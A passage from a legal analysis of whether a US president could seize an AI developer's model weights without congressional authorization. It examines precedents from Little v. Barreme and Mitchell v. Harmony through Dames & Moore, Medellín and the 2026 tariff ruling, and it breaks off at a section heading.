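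But the provisional peace articles of 1782 listed the thirteen states by name and recognized them as "free, sovereign and independent States." Julius Goebel, a law professor at Columbia, pointed out in 1938 that the final treaty did much the same. He also found that a justice in a 1795 case Sutherland had cited described the states as exercising external sovereignty.

David Levitan went further in 1946. He found that states had exercised the power to make treaties, and wrote of Sutherland's account, "It simply was not so." He also traced the theory to Sutherland's own earlier work, remarking that Sutherland had the rare luck to give his own writings and speeches "the status of the law." Sutherland, a former senator from Utah, had published the theory in a Senate document in 1910 and again in his 1919 book, and the opinion repeated some of the wording.

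As Levitan accepted, there is nothing wrong with a judge holding on to an old idea. The bigger problem is that neither side's brief discussed whether the president had independent power, as Fisher found when he read them. The government described the embargo throughout as an exercise of legislative authority, so the defendants had no reason to attack the sole-organ theory, and the Court adopted it without hearing arguments against it.

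### The defenders

Even so, judges still cite the case. Fisher repeats the scholar Anthony Simones's remark that for every scholar who hates *Curtiss-Wright*, there seems to be a judge who loves it. In 1950, for example, the Court used it to uphold the exclusion of a German woman who had married an American soldier, and called the power to keep foreigners out "inherent in the executive power to control the foreign affairs of the nation." That decision is a better authority for inherent power than *Curtiss-Wright*. But it also involved a statute and regulations made under it, and it concerned a foreigner at the border, where governments have always had more freedom than they have over a citizen's property.

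A few scholars defend Sutherland on the merits. In a 1994 biography, Hadley Arkes agreed that the separate states never had sovereignty in international relations. He also argued that Congress had not really legislated in 1934, because the joint resolution lacked "the solemnity and the properties of a statute." If that were right, the embargo would look much more like Roosevelt's own act. But both houses passed the resolution, Roosevelt signed it, and it carried a prison sentence, so it seems to have had everything a statute needs.

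H. Jefferson Powell agrees with the critics about what the sole-organ sentence meant, but thinks Marshall believed presidents had some independent authority to make foreign policy. If Powell is right, part of Sutherland's conclusion would stand without Sutherland's evidence. That still leaves open how far the authority goes, and a power to set policy toward China is quite different from a power to take over an American data center.

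Although dicta are not binding, these also have force in practice, because a lower court would be the first to hear a challenge to a weights seizure, and lower courts are reluctant to ignore the Supreme Court. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington said that it generally had to treat the Supreme Court's carefully considered language as authoritative, even when it was dictum, and cited *Curtiss-Wright* five times. The Supreme Court narrowed *Curtiss-Wright* in 2015, so a judge would now find it easier to set aside the sole-organ passage.

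Presidents' lawyers still have good reason to cite *Curtiss-Wright*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown 'Gloss' Idea*, about the American operation in Venezuela, predicted that ambitious administration lawyers would avoid Jackson's framework, which emphasizes Congress, and turn to *Curtiss-Wright*.

### The 2026 argument for power over foreign trade

John Eastman of the Claremont Institute made a bold version of that argument in *How the Supreme Court's tariff split gives Trump an opening* (2026), a Blaze Media opinion article published after the Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs. He quoted the sole-organ passage and concluded that Roosevelt could have banned the arms sales "even without the act of Congress at issue." A president, he argued, should therefore be able to impose tariffs as a tool of foreign policy without a statute.

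The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, but Eastman argues that a tariff "wears two hats" because it can be both a tax and an instrument of foreign policy. Supporters of a weights seizure could similarly argue that taking the servers would be both a taking of property and a way of dealing with China.

The claim about Roosevelt is a fair reading of Sutherland's dictum, but it was not the Court's holding, and the rest of the case counts against it. The defendants faced prison because Congress had created a crime and set the penalty. Without the resolution, Roosevelt could have announced that he opposed the sales, but prosecutors would have had no offense to charge. In the 150 years of embargo laws that Sutherland cited, Congress repeatedly gave presidents permission, which suggests that they needed it.

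Earlier officials didn't think they had this power either. In 1915, Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan had to explain why the United States allowed arms sales to Britain and its allies during the war in Europe. His *Letter from William Jennings Bryan to the Chairman of the Senate Committee* (1915) states flatly that the president had no power to stop Americans from selling ammunition to the countries at war. Congress had passed an arms embargo law in 1912, but it covered only countries in the Americas. Bryan was answering complaints about American neutrality, so he had a reason to say the government couldn't stop the sales, and his view doesn't bind later presidents. Still, he denied the power that Eastman thinks Roosevelt had nineteen years later.

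Roosevelt's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with the "plenary and exclusive" language. He was struggling with Congress to get discretionary authority over arms embargoes, and a president who could already impose them on his own would have had much less reason to do that. The historian Edward Purcell has argued that the language probably came from Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, a former secretary of state, though this is an inference. Purcell thinks the justices accepted it partly to help Roosevelt in his struggle with Congress.

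If Eastman is nevertheless right that a president needs no statute to stop Americans from selling strategic goods to a foreign state, the president could order a developer not to sell its weights to a Chinese company. That power would help if the developer wanted to sell. It would not let federal officers take possession of the weights, because even the embargo Eastman imagines would have left the machine guns with the company that made them.

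## Earlier attempts to stop ships, goods and cables without a statute

A statute authorized Roosevelt's ban on arms sales to Bolivia. Other presidents and officers have interfered with private property for foreign-policy or wartime reasons when congressional authorization was doubtful or missing, and some of these actions led to lawsuits. Three of the disputes were about trade: a merchant ship coming from a French port in 1799, a telegraph cable to Florida in 1920 and a cargo of Canadian potatoes in 1949. Two were about property that an enemy might capture, in Mexico in 1847 and in Manila in 1941. Selling model weights to a Chinese company would be trade, while theft by Chinese spies would be closer to capture.

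### A ship sailing the wrong way

In 1799 American and French ships were fighting at sea, though neither country had declared war. Congress had banned American trade with France and its colonies. To enforce the ban, it let the president instruct naval captains to stop suspicious American ships on the high seas and seize any sailing to a French port. As reproduced in the Supreme Court's report of the case, the statute did not authorize captains to seize ships sailing from one.

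A smuggler who reached a French port unseen could therefore sail home safely. The navy tried to close that gap by ordering captains to watch for American ships with Danish or other foreign papers that were "bound to or from French ports."

That December two American frigates captured the *Flying Fish* near Hispaniola as it carried coffee from Jérémie, a port under French rule, to the Danish island of St. Thomas. The ship was Danish, but Captain Little of the frigate *Boston* had some reason to think it was American, because its master spoke English with an American accent and had worked for years on American vessels. The owner, a Prussian living on St. Thomas, got the ship back, and a court awarded him $8,504 in damages.

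The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1804, in *Little v. Barreme*. Chief Justice John Marshall, who had called the president the nation's "sole organ" in an 1800 speech, thought the president might have been able to order seizures like this if Congress had passed no law on the subject. But Congress had passed a law that provided for seizures inside the United States, and on the high seas only for ships heading to a French port. Marshall inferred that Congress meant to exclude any other seizure at sea, so Little would have had no right to detain the *Flying Fish* even if it had been American.

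Congress ruled out what the navy did by authorizing something narrower, not by expressly forbidding it. Frankfurter and Jackson would reason the same way about the steel mills a century and a half later. Marshall accepted that the navy's reading would have made the trade ban work better, since smugglers could so easily evade the law as Congress wrote it, but he still ruled against Captain Little. A president who seized weights because the export control laws do nothing to stop hackers would be making much the same argument as the navy, and it might be just as true.

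The president's lawyers would prefer to quote Marshall's remark about acting without a statute. The remark is dictum, and it concerned only ships that their owners had already forfeited by trading with France, so Marshall was imagining a president enforcing a ban that Congress had passed. A developer whose network the Chinese have broken into hasn't violated any ban.

Marshall at first wanted to excuse Little because military officers have to obey orders, but his colleagues changed his mind. He concluded that the orders could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain ..." A developer today would more likely ask a judge to stop the seizure, as the steel companies did, than sue the officer who carried it out. In either kind of suit, an order from the president doesn't make a seizure lawful if the president had no power to give it.

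### The cable at Miami Beach

Before radio and satellites, undersea telegraph cables carried most messages between continents, and presidents claimed the power to decide whether a foreign cable could come ashore. Western Union, an American company, tested that claim in 1920. It had agreed with a British company to connect the United States to Brazil, with the British company laying a cable from Brazil to Barbados and Western Union laying one from Barbados to Miami Beach. The Brazilian government had given the British company a monopoly that kept American companies from running direct cables to Brazil.

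President Wilson forbade Western Union to land its cable. In August he ordered five destroyers to patrol the Florida coast and stop the cable by force if necessary, according to the Dominion's *Blocking a Cable* (1920). A newspaper editorial from the time, *Cable Dispute Means Much*, claims that a warship fired a warning shot at the cable-laying ship. Western Union left the end of the cable on a buoy just over three nautical miles from the beach.

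The company then planned to get around the blockade by splicing one of its three existing cables between Key West and Cuba into the unfinished line. Its president, Newcomb Carlton, told a Senate subcommittee in December that Western Union would do this whatever Wilson and the State Department thought. The Associated Press (1920) reported that the same subcommittee was considering an administration bill to give the executive complete control over cable landings. The State Department maintained that its refusal followed American precedent, but it evidently also wanted a statute.

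The government asked a federal court in New York to block the landing and to keep messages to and from Brazil off the Key West cable. Judge Augustus Hand refused in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1921). He accepted that Congress could regulate cables under its power over foreign commerce, and asked whether the president could do so when Congress hadn't.

One argument was that the United States, as a sovereign nation, must have all the usual sovereign powers. Hand replied that this might well be true of the nation, but it didn't follow that the president had those powers. The same reply works against the sovereignty theory that Sutherland put into *Curtiss-Wright* fifteen years later.

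Hand also wrote that Congress's failure to use a power it had was no proof that another branch could use it instead. That view is less generous to the president than Jackson's second category. Hand worried that if a president could bar a cable without a statute, as the government claimed, he could presumably also bar opium because it was harmful, or silk and steel because the imports might lower American wages.

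Hand still thought the president could repel forces that came to the country with an apparently hostile purpose, even without a declaration of war. If an attack reasonably seemed imminent, the president would decide how serious it was and how to stop it, and the courts would probably have no say. Hand left open whether a president could seize cables inside an area of military operations. But nobody had suggested that Western Union had any hostile purpose at Miami Beach.

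A president who wanted to seize weights during a Chinese intrusion would try to fit the seizure into the first of those exceptions. The intrusion would at least have a hostile purpose, which the cable dispute lacked. But Hand was describing force against the attackers, and he doubted that a president could seize a cable without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

Western Union also won on appeal, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1921). Congress had sometimes permitted or prohibited cable landings, presidents had sometimes done so on their own, and some companies had landed cables without asking anybody. The judges found this past practice too mixed to establish a presidential power. The ruling is a warning to lawyers who hope to rely on acquiescence, because the record was far less consistent than the public-land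 withdrawals that Frankfurter cited. The judges also leaned toward thinking that an older telegraph statute gave Western Union a right to land its cable.

#### Congress supplies the power

The new administration of Warren Harding went to Congress. Charles Evans Hughes, then secretary of state, told a House committee that litigation over the Miami cable had created an emergency "of unusual importance," according to *Foreign Cables*, a May 1921 wire report from the Aus.-N.Z. Cable Assn. Hughes wanted a law in 1921, although he may later have supplied the "plenary and exclusive" language in *Curtiss-Wright*.

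Three months after Hand's ruling, Congress gave the president power over cable landings in the *Act of May 27, 1921*, usually called the Cable Landing License Act. The Act bars anyone from landing or operating a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a written license from the president. The president may withhold or revoke a license to promote the country's security, to protect American interests abroad or to help American companies win landing rights in other countries, but only after notice and a hearing. The president may also physically prevent an unlicensed landing. Courts can order a company to stop operating a cable or remove it, and anyone who knowingly breaks the licensing rule faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

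The act remains in force. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a 1954 executive order gave the licensing work to the Federal Communications Commission. The section titled *Preventing landing or operating of cables; injunction* was still in the Code in August 2026.

Congress gave the president nearly all the power Wilson had claimed, including the power to stop a cable from landing, but it did not let the government seize and operate the cable. The act also gives companies a hearing, which Wilson did not offer when he used destroyers. A license requirement works for companies that want to do business abroad, because they must apply for permission, but it does not help against thieves, who would not apply.

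Congress acted unusually quickly, in three months, partly because the navy had already stopped the cable from coming ashore. But Chinese hackers might finish copying a model's weights in an afternoon. The cable dispute is therefore better evidence that a president can wait for Congress during a commercial deal than during an intrusion.

The rulings against Wilson's claim are weaker precedent than they may seem. In *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Company* (1922), the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in a brief order because the two sides had agreed to end the case. The justices dismissed the government's suit "without prejudice," which left the government free to sue again, and they said nothing about the president's power. A modern judge could adopt Hand's reasoning but would not have to follow it.

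### Canadian potatoes

In 1948 American farmers grew an enormous potato crop, and the government had promised to buy, at a guaranteed price, whatever they couldn't sell. Canada had a huge crop too, and its potatoes were cheaper. Every Canadian potato Americans ate could leave the government with another American potato to buy.

Congress had already provided a procedure for imports that threatened the price program. The president could have the Tariff Commission investigate and hold a hearing, and could then limit imports if the facts justified it, though not to less than half of their earlier level. Instead of using this procedure, the State Department exchanged notes with the Canadian ambassador. Canada agreed to stop exporting potatoes for eating and to allow exports of seed potatoes only if American importers promised not to divert them for use as food. This was an executive agreement,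 a deal with a foreign government that the president makes without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty.

Guy W. Capps, Inc., a Virginia importer, bought 48,544 hundred-pound sacks of Canadian seed potatoes and told the exporter by telegram that they were for planting in Florida and Georgia. It then sold them to a subsidiary of the A&P grocery chain. The government sued Capps for about $150,000, arguing that people had eaten the potatoes and that the government had to buy American ones as a result.

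The federal appeals court in Richmond ruled for Capps in April 1953, less than a year after the steel case. *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc* (Parker, 1953) called the agreement with Canada void because the administration had ignored the procedure Congress laid down, with no investigation, findings or proclamation. Chief Judge John Parker quoted Jackson on presidential power at its "lowest ebb," and added that it made no difference whether the agreement was better policy than the statute.

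The government had also claimed inherent power for the president. Parker agreed that presidents have some inherent powers, including command of the armed forces, but said power over foreign commerce isn't one of them, because the Constitution gives it to Congress. He would have rejected the suit even if the agreement had been valid, because Congress had never authorized the government to sue for damages over a breach of this kind of trade rule.

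Parker's broad statement about foreign commerce would count against a president who wanted to block a sale of weights without a statute, but he qualified it. He wrote that "whatever the power" of the president to make trade agreements when Congress has not acted, the president may not use one to avoid a rule that Congress has made. This narrower ruling was enough to decide the case.

In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc*, the Supreme Court affirmed in 1955 because it agreed with the trial judge that the government had not proved any breach of contract (Burton, 1955). Capps had sold seed potatoes, labeled as such, in planting season, to a company that regularly dealt in them. The government's best evidence was a few retail sales, including ten pounds that a grocery in St. Augustine sold to two women who appeared to be housewives. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the Court had no occasion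 to consider the other questions, so it did not rule on the president's power and neither approved nor disapproved Parker's views on foreign commerce.

The government's lawyers could also answer Parker by arguing that the purposes differ. The deal with Canada was foreign in form, but it was meant to protect an American farm program. An order to keep frontier models from China would have a much stronger foreign purpose. Parker's reasoning gives this argument little support, though, because he asked which branch the Constitution put in charge of commerce, not why the president wanted to regulate it.

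### Harmony's wagons

Manuel Harmony, a New York merchant born in Spain, left Missouri in May 1846 with wagons full of goods to sell in northern Mexico. Congress had recognized a state of war with Mexico two weeks earlier, but the news had not reached him. The army halted him and other traders, then let them follow the troops and sell in the places it captured. The government hoped trade would win over the local population.

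Early in 1847 Harmony decided to go no farther. Colonel Alexander Doniphan was about to march some 300 miles to the city of Chihuahua, and he ordered Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell to make Harmony come too. Mitchell compelled him by threatening force. The army used Harmony's wagons and mules in battle, most of the mules were lost, and Harmony couldn't find buyers in Chihuahua. When the Americans left the city, his goods stayed behind and the Mexican authorities confiscated them. One reason Mitchell later gave for the seizure was that it kept the goods out of enemy hands.

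Harmony sued Mitchell in New York. The jurors awarded Harmony $90,806.44 without leaving their seats, and Mitchell appealed. Attorney General John Crittenden argued for Mitchell that an officer in the field had to decide how dangerous the situation was, and that judges should respect the decision unless it was corrupt, malicious or unreasonable. He also argued that a reasonable fear of capture should be enough, without proof of an "immediate" or "urgent" threat.

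In the Supreme Court case *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted that the military may sometimes take or destroy private property to keep it from an enemy, or take it for its own use in an emergency. In either case, the danger must be "immediate and impending," or the need too urgent to wait for the civil authorities. The government then has to pay the owner, but the officer has done nothing wrong.

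Taney excused an officer who had reasonable grounds to believe the danger was immediate, even if the information later turned out to be false. But honest judgment alone was not enough. The officer had to prove what the emergency was, and a jury decided whether it was too pressing to wait. Mitchell could not prove one, since no enemy threatened the camp where he took the wagons and Doniphan wanted them for a distant expedition. Taney called that expedition patriotic and gallant, but ruled that its success could not justify taking Harmony's property.

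The trial judge, Samuel Nelson, had told the jury that the danger must be immediate, because if a remote risk of capture were enough, every citizen's property near a frontier "would be liable to be seized or destroyed." Model weights are always at some risk of that sort because foreign spies want them. Under Taney's test, a report that China had ambitious plans to steal American models would not justify taking one from its developer, but evidence that an intruder had started copying the file might. Even then, the government would have to explain why nothing short of a seizure would work, which could be hard if the developer was able and willing to unplug its own servers.

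Mitchell also argued that Harmony had secretly meant to trade with the enemy. Taney said that proof of such a plan would have fully justified the seizure, but that rumors and suspicions did not. He was applying a rule that citizens may not trade with a public enemy in wartime. The United States is not at war with China, so his statement gives less support than it seems to for a president who learns that a developer is about to send its weights there.

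The lack of a war also limits how far a president could rely on *Mitchell* in a theft. Taney was writing about when a military officer facing a public enemy has to pay for what he took, not about how much power the Constitution gives a president in peacetime. But he did not confine the rule to foreign soil. He wrote that Mitchell's distance from home gave him no more authority over a citizen's property than he would have had in the United States under similar circumstances. An officer facing a real wartime emergency in California would presumably have the same power as one in Chihuahua.

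Hand and Taney seem to disagree about who judges the danger. Hand would leave it to the president if an attack was imminent, while Taney left it to a jury. They may differ because Hand had in mind a president fighting off foreign forces, and Taney was ruling on a claim by Harmony, an American who wanted his property back. Taney's rule seems the better fit for a developer challenging a seizure, who would be in Harmony's position. But a court would probably defer more to a president's warning about Chinese spies than Taney did to a lieutenant colonel.

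### The oil depots in Manila

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines in December 1941, the Philippines were under American rule and several oil companies had terminals in Manila's Pandacan district. Within days the U.S. Army stationed an officer at the terminals, restricted civilian sales and requisitioned much of the fuel. On December 25, as Japanese troops advanced, it sent the companies letters requisitioning the terminals themselves. Caltex insisted on a receipt and got one in pencil. On December 31, as Japanese troops were entering Manila, army engineers finished blowing up the terminals and destroying the remaining fuel.

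After the war the government paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the army had used or destroyed. It refused to pay for the terminals, and the companies sued under the Fifth Amendment. They won in the Court of Claims, but the Supreme Court reversed, 7–2, in December 1952.

This was six months after the steel case, and some of the same people were involved. Holmes Baldridge, who had defended Truman's inherent power in the steel case in district court, argued for the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had dissented when the steel case reached the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. According to Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*, the justices who joined him included Jackson, Frankfurter, Burton and Clark, who had all voted against Truman in June.

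Vinson (1952), in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc. et al*, relied mainly on an 1887 opinion about railroad bridges that a retreating Union army had destroyed. The Court had said in that opinion that such losses fall on the owner as a consequence of war. Vinson also cited the old rule that officials may pull down a few houses to stop a fire from destroying a town. In a footnote, he recalled that the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down in 1666 for fear of being sued, and half the city burned.

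The companies cited *Mitchell*, where Taney had said the government must pay. Vinson answered that the army had put Harmony's wagons to use, whereas in Manila it wanted only to stop the enemy from using the terminals. The companies' property, he wrote, "was destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use." He also did not think the word "requisitioned" in the army's letters changed anything, since in practice it meant that the companies had to leave before the demolition.

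The goal in Manila was to deny property to an enemy, which is closer to the purpose of seizing weights than the goal in any of the other cases. If a court accepted the comparison and required no payment, Douglas's objection in the steel case would be much weaker, because it rested on Congress's control of federal money.

The comparison has problems, though. Army engineers destroyed the terminals, while officials protecting weights would normally keep at least one copy and might be tempted to use it. Justices Douglas and Black agreed that the army could destroy the terminals, but still thought the public should compensate the companies because the army did it to help win the war. Vinson himself said that no rigid rule could separate the losses the government must pay for from those it need not, and that each case depended on its facts, which in Manila included a declared war and an enemy already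 in the city.

The bigger problem with relying on *Caltex* is that the companies conceded the army's power to destroy the terminals, so the justices had to decide only who would pay. A president's lawyers can cite the case to limit the compensation owed for a lawful seizure, but they would first have to show that the seizure was lawful.

The two weeks before the letters may offer a president a more useful example than the explosion. The companies kept running the terminals during that time, with an officer on site and civilian sales tightly restricted, and the Court of Claims found that the army had not yet taken them. The companies didn't challenge that finding in the Supreme Court. By analogy, if a government officer watched over a developer's security and restricted access to the weights, the developer might have no claim for compensation. The president would still need legal authority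 to send the officer in.

### Which dispute fits a theft, and which a sale

*Mitchell* is the closest of the five to a theft of weights. It concerns an American's property that a foreign power might obtain, and Taney set out a test for when an officer may take such property without waiting for a court or Congress. A theft in progress might meet the test's immediacy requirement, but the president would have to persuade a judge to apply a wartime rule in peacetime.

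The closest earlier case to blocking a sale of weights is Western Union's cable. The company wanted to carry out a contract with a foreign partner, and the president tried to stop it on foreign-policy grounds before Congress had given him the power. Weights are more dangerous in the wrong hands than a telegraph line, and they would be leaving the country instead of arriving. But Hand objected that regulating foreign commerce belongs to Congress, and a sale of weights to a Chinese company is foreign commerce. If Congress has already set up a licensing procedure for the sale, the president also has to overcome *Little* and *Capps*, where officials lost because they bypassed a procedure Congress had chosen.

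| Dispute | Foreign aim | How immediate was the danger? | What Congress had said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Little v. Barreme* (1804) | Stop American trade with France during fighting at sea | No immediate danger, only suspicion of illegal trade | Navy could seize ships sailing to French ports, with no mention of ships coming from them | Captain liable for damages |
| *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852) | Keep goods from Mexico and support a march on Chihuahua | Enemy more than 200 miles away | Recognized the war; its laws allowed the trade when Harmony set out | Officer liable for $90,806.44 |
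| *United States v. Western Union* (1921) | Keep out a cable tied to a British monopoly in Brazil | No hostile purpose alleged | No statute giving the president control; an older telegraph law may have favored the company | Government lost in two courts; Congress passed a licensing law; Supreme Court dismissed the suit by agreement |
| *United States v. Caltex* (1952) | Deny oil depots to Japan | Japanese troops entering the city | Declared war | No compensation for the terminals; nobody disputed the army's power |
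| *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (4th Cir. 1953) | Limit potato imports through a deal with Canada | None, beyond the cost of a farm program | Required an investigation, a hearing and a proclamation | Agreement void; Supreme Court affirmed because the government had not proved a breach |

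## Dames &amp; Moore v. Regan (1981), the Iran claims case

A president who seized model weights without a statute authorizing it would want to rely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. In that 1981 case, a dispute over money that Iran owed to American companies, the Supreme Court treated Congress's silence as something close to consent. In 1921, Judge Hand had refused to treat Congress's silence about telegraph cables as permission for President Wilson to block one.

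The dispute arose after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president control foreign property and transactions during a declared emergency.

Many American companies had claims against Iran, and the frozen property was the obvious source of payment. Treasury rules let them ask a court for an attachment, an order that holds a defendant's property so it is still there if the plaintiff wins. But attachments required a license, and the government could revoke any license at any time. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it $3,436,694.30 for studying possible sites for a nuclear power plant. It sued in December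 1979, and the court attached the property of several Iranian banks.

### The hostage deal and the three orders

On January 19, 1981, the United States and Iran reached an agreement through Algeria, and Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States promised to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran and to send back the Iranian assets in American banks by July 19. A new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal would decide the claims instead. One billion dollars of the returned money would go into an account at the Bank of England to pay the tribunal's awards.

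To carry out the agreement, Carter cancelled the attachments and ordered the banks to send the frozen assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for transfer to Iran. Five weeks later, President Reagan suspended every claim in American courts that the new tribunal might hear. A suspended claim would revive if the tribunal decided it lacked jurisdiction over the claim.

Dames & Moore had meanwhile won its case, and officials in Washington State had announced a sheriff's sale of Iranian property to pay the debt. The company sued the government to save its judgment and its attachments. The Supreme Court heard the case on June 24 and ruled on July 2, in time for the deadline. All nine justices agreed that the presidents had the power to take all three actions. Two justices wrote separately, but they differed from the majority only over compensation.

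### What the emergency statute covered

Justice William Rehnquist's opinion, in the Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 453* (1983), easily upheld the first two orders. IEEPA lets a president "nullify" rights in property in which a foreign country has an interest, and "direct and compel" its transfer. Dames & Moore argued that the president could only keep the freeze or lift it. Rehnquist rejected that reading because it would give those verbs no effect. He also thought it would defeat the purpose of a freeze, which was to give the president a "bargaining chip." If every creditor could tie up part of the frozen property, the president might have nothing left to bargain with.

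Cancelling the attachments and moving the assets therefore fell into Jackson's first category. That part of the decision does not support a president who acts without statutory authority.

Dames & Moore also didn't own the assets in dispute, whereas a developer owns its weights and holds them without anyone's license. The assets were Iran's, and the company had only attachments, legal holds that the government had allowed on the condition that it could end them. Rehnquist concluded that the company had no property interest in the attachments that would require compensation. He also accepted, in a footnote, that IEEPA doesn't let a president take title even to a foreign government's assets.

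### What no statute covered

Reagan's suspension of the claims was harder to justify. Rehnquist held that IEEPA didn't cover suits for money, because they seek to establish that the defendant owes a debt and don't concern any particular property in the United States. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which directs the president to use means short of war to free Americans wrongly imprisoned by a foreign government. Rehnquist doubted that this law covered the suspension either. Congress had been worried about countries that refused to recognize the American citizenship of their former subjects, whereas the militants in Tehran took their hostages because they were Americans.

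Rehnquist found that the same two statutes didn't authorize the suspension but were "highly relevant in the looser sense" that they showed Congress accepted broad presidential discretion in a crisis of this kind. He reasoned that Congress can't foresee everything a president may need to do, so its failure to grant a specific power doesn't imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security.

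In Dames & Moore, Rehnquist inferred from the laws on foreign emergencies that Congress was content for the president to go somewhat further than those laws authorized. Frankfurter and Jackson had drawn nearly the opposite inference in the steel case, reading related laws to mean that Congress had ruled out what it had not granted. A judge in a case about seizing model weights could find some support for either inference.

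Rehnquist limited his argument, though. He wrote that related laws may invite a president to act "at least" where nothing shows that Congress wanted otherwise and where, as in this case, Congress has a history of tolerating the same sort of conduct.

### Two centuries of settling claims

Presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments without the Senate's consent since at least 1799. Rehnquist cited a count of at least eighty executive agreements on such claims between 1817 and 1917, and listed ten binding settlements since 1952, including an $80 million settlement with China.

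Congress had acted in ways that suggested it accepted presidents settling claims by executive agreement. In 1949 it created a commission to divide the money from a settlement with Yugoslavia and from any later settlements, and it amended the law repeatedly as new settlements came in. It considered bills that would have required its approval for executive agreements but didn't pass them. Congress wrote IEEPA partly to restrain presidents, but a Senate report said the law should not impede the settlement of claims.

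Rehnquist relied on two ideas about past practice without separating them. The first, from Frankfurter's opinion in the steel case, was that long practice can become a "gloss" on the words "executive Power." The second was acquiescence, which Rehnquist took from *Midwest Oil*, where the Court presumed from long practice that Congress had consented. The difference could matter in a later dispute. Congress can withdraw its consent by passing a law, but the Congressional Research Service notes that gloss could bind both branches if it becomes part of the Constitution's meaning.

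### Would a weights seizure qualify?

Besides the long practice, Rehnquist relied on a settlement with a foreign state, a substitute tribunal and the absence of any objection from Congress. The government would have difficulty showing any of these in defense of a seizure of model weights.

An order to take a developer's servers would not settle any dispute with China. A president could try to bring the seizure closer to the facts of *Dames & Moore* by first agreeing with Beijing that each country would keep its most dangerous models in government custody, then taking the weights to carry out the agreement. That would at least resolve a dispute with a foreign state, but the agreements Rehnquist relied on settled claims against foreign governments and did not dispose of property that Americans held at home.

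*Dames & Moore* would apply better to a claim arising from a theft than to a seizure meant to prevent one. If Chinese hackers stole a developer's weights, the developer might have a claim against China, and a president might give up that claim as part of a larger deal. The decision offers real support for giving up the claim, but much less for seizing the weights.

The president's lawyers have a good answer to the point about ownership. The frozen assets were Iranian, but the claims were American property, or something very like it, and Reagan suspended them without asking the claimants. The Court therefore let a president interfere with citizens' property for foreign-policy reasons. Still, those claims were rights against a foreign government, and their value had always depended partly on diplomacy. Model weights, by contrast, are valuable to their developer regardless of relations between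 the United States and China.

The tribunal mattered because it gave the claimants something in return. Rehnquist thought it would be naive to be too hopeful about their chances there, but its existence made the deal look like a real settlement. A president could make the seizure of model weights fairer by offering the developer a hearing before an independent panel, but this would be a weaker substitute than the tribunal was for the Iran claimants. A claim is a right to a decision and perhaps some money, which another tribunal can provide, but a panel can't make up for months in which the developer could not run its models while competitors released new ones.

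Rehnquist left open whether suspending a claim was a taking of property, but he held that a company that thought so could sue the government in the Court of Claims. Justice Lewis Powell would also have allowed such suits over the attachments. He wrote that the government must pay when it uses a few people's lawful claims as bargaining chips. Under *Dames & Moore*, a developer could therefore demand compensation even if the president had the power to seize its weights.

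The ruling depended partly on Congress's reaction to the Iran agreement. By July 1981, Congress had had more than five months to object. It had held hearings but had not passed even a resolution against the deal, and a Senate committee had called the tribunal "of vital importance to the United States." Rehnquist contrasted this with Congress's response to a 1973 agreement to settle more than $105 million in claims against Czechoslovakia for $20.5 million, which Congress quickly ordered the government to renegotiate.

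A few days of congressional silence after officers took over a data center would be very little evidence that Congress approved. Months of silence would be stronger evidence, but the developer would probably be in court on the first day. Truman lost the steel seizure case despite Congress's silence after the seizure, because of what Congress had decided beforehand.

### President Bush's memorandum to the state courts

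*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) tested how far *Dames & Moore* reached beyond money claims. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans whom American officials had not told in time of their right to contact their consulate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), President George W. Bush issued a memorandum instructing state courts to give effect to the ruling. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, who was on death row.

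Medellín lost 6–3, as Oxford University Press recounts. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the treaties did not make the international court's ruling enforceable in American courts without further legislation, and that the president's memorandum couldn't make it enforceable either.

The government had cited the claims-settlement cases, including *Dames & Moore*. Roberts answered that those cases covered a narrow set of circumstances and rested on a very long practice, whereas the government itself had called Bush's order unprecedented. He accepted that Bush had compelling reasons for the order, including good relations with other countries, but concluded that those reasons did not give Bush the power to make domestic law.

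This weakens a president's argument based on the importance of keeping weights from China. The threat might be far more serious than a dispute over consular rights, but Roberts was asking where the president's power came from.

The president's lawyers could reply that Bush had tried to override state criminal procedure, which the Constitution protects from federal officials in ways that it doesn't protect a company. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer Roberts's point about practice. The Texas court gave a different reason for rejecting the memorandum, distinguishing an agreement with another country from an order that a president issues alone. Quigley writes in *President Bush's Directive on Foreigners Under Arrest* that the Supreme Court did not insist on this distinction. A court that did insist on it could easily reject a weights seizure, unless the president had first made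 a deal with China.

### "Exceedingly narrow"

The government cited *Dames & Moore* again when it defended President Trump's emergency tariffs. Roberts, writing for six justices in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), replied that *Dames & Moore* was "exceedingly narrow" and had nothing to do with tariffs. A footnote collects Rehnquist's warnings, including his statement that the Court was not trying to lay down general guidelines for other situations. Roberts thought these warnings should have stopped the main dissent from citing the case.

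Rehnquist wrote cautiously and under a diplomatic deadline. He expressly declined to hold that presidents have complete power to settle claims, even against foreign governments.

The tariff case was about the meaning of IEEPA, so Roberts had no reason to discuss acquiescence, and a lawyer could fairly say that the acquiescence half of *Dames & Moore* is intact. But anyone who wants to extend that half from debts owed by Iran to the property of an American AI company now has to explain away how a majority of the Court recently described the whole case.

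### The best case for acquiescence

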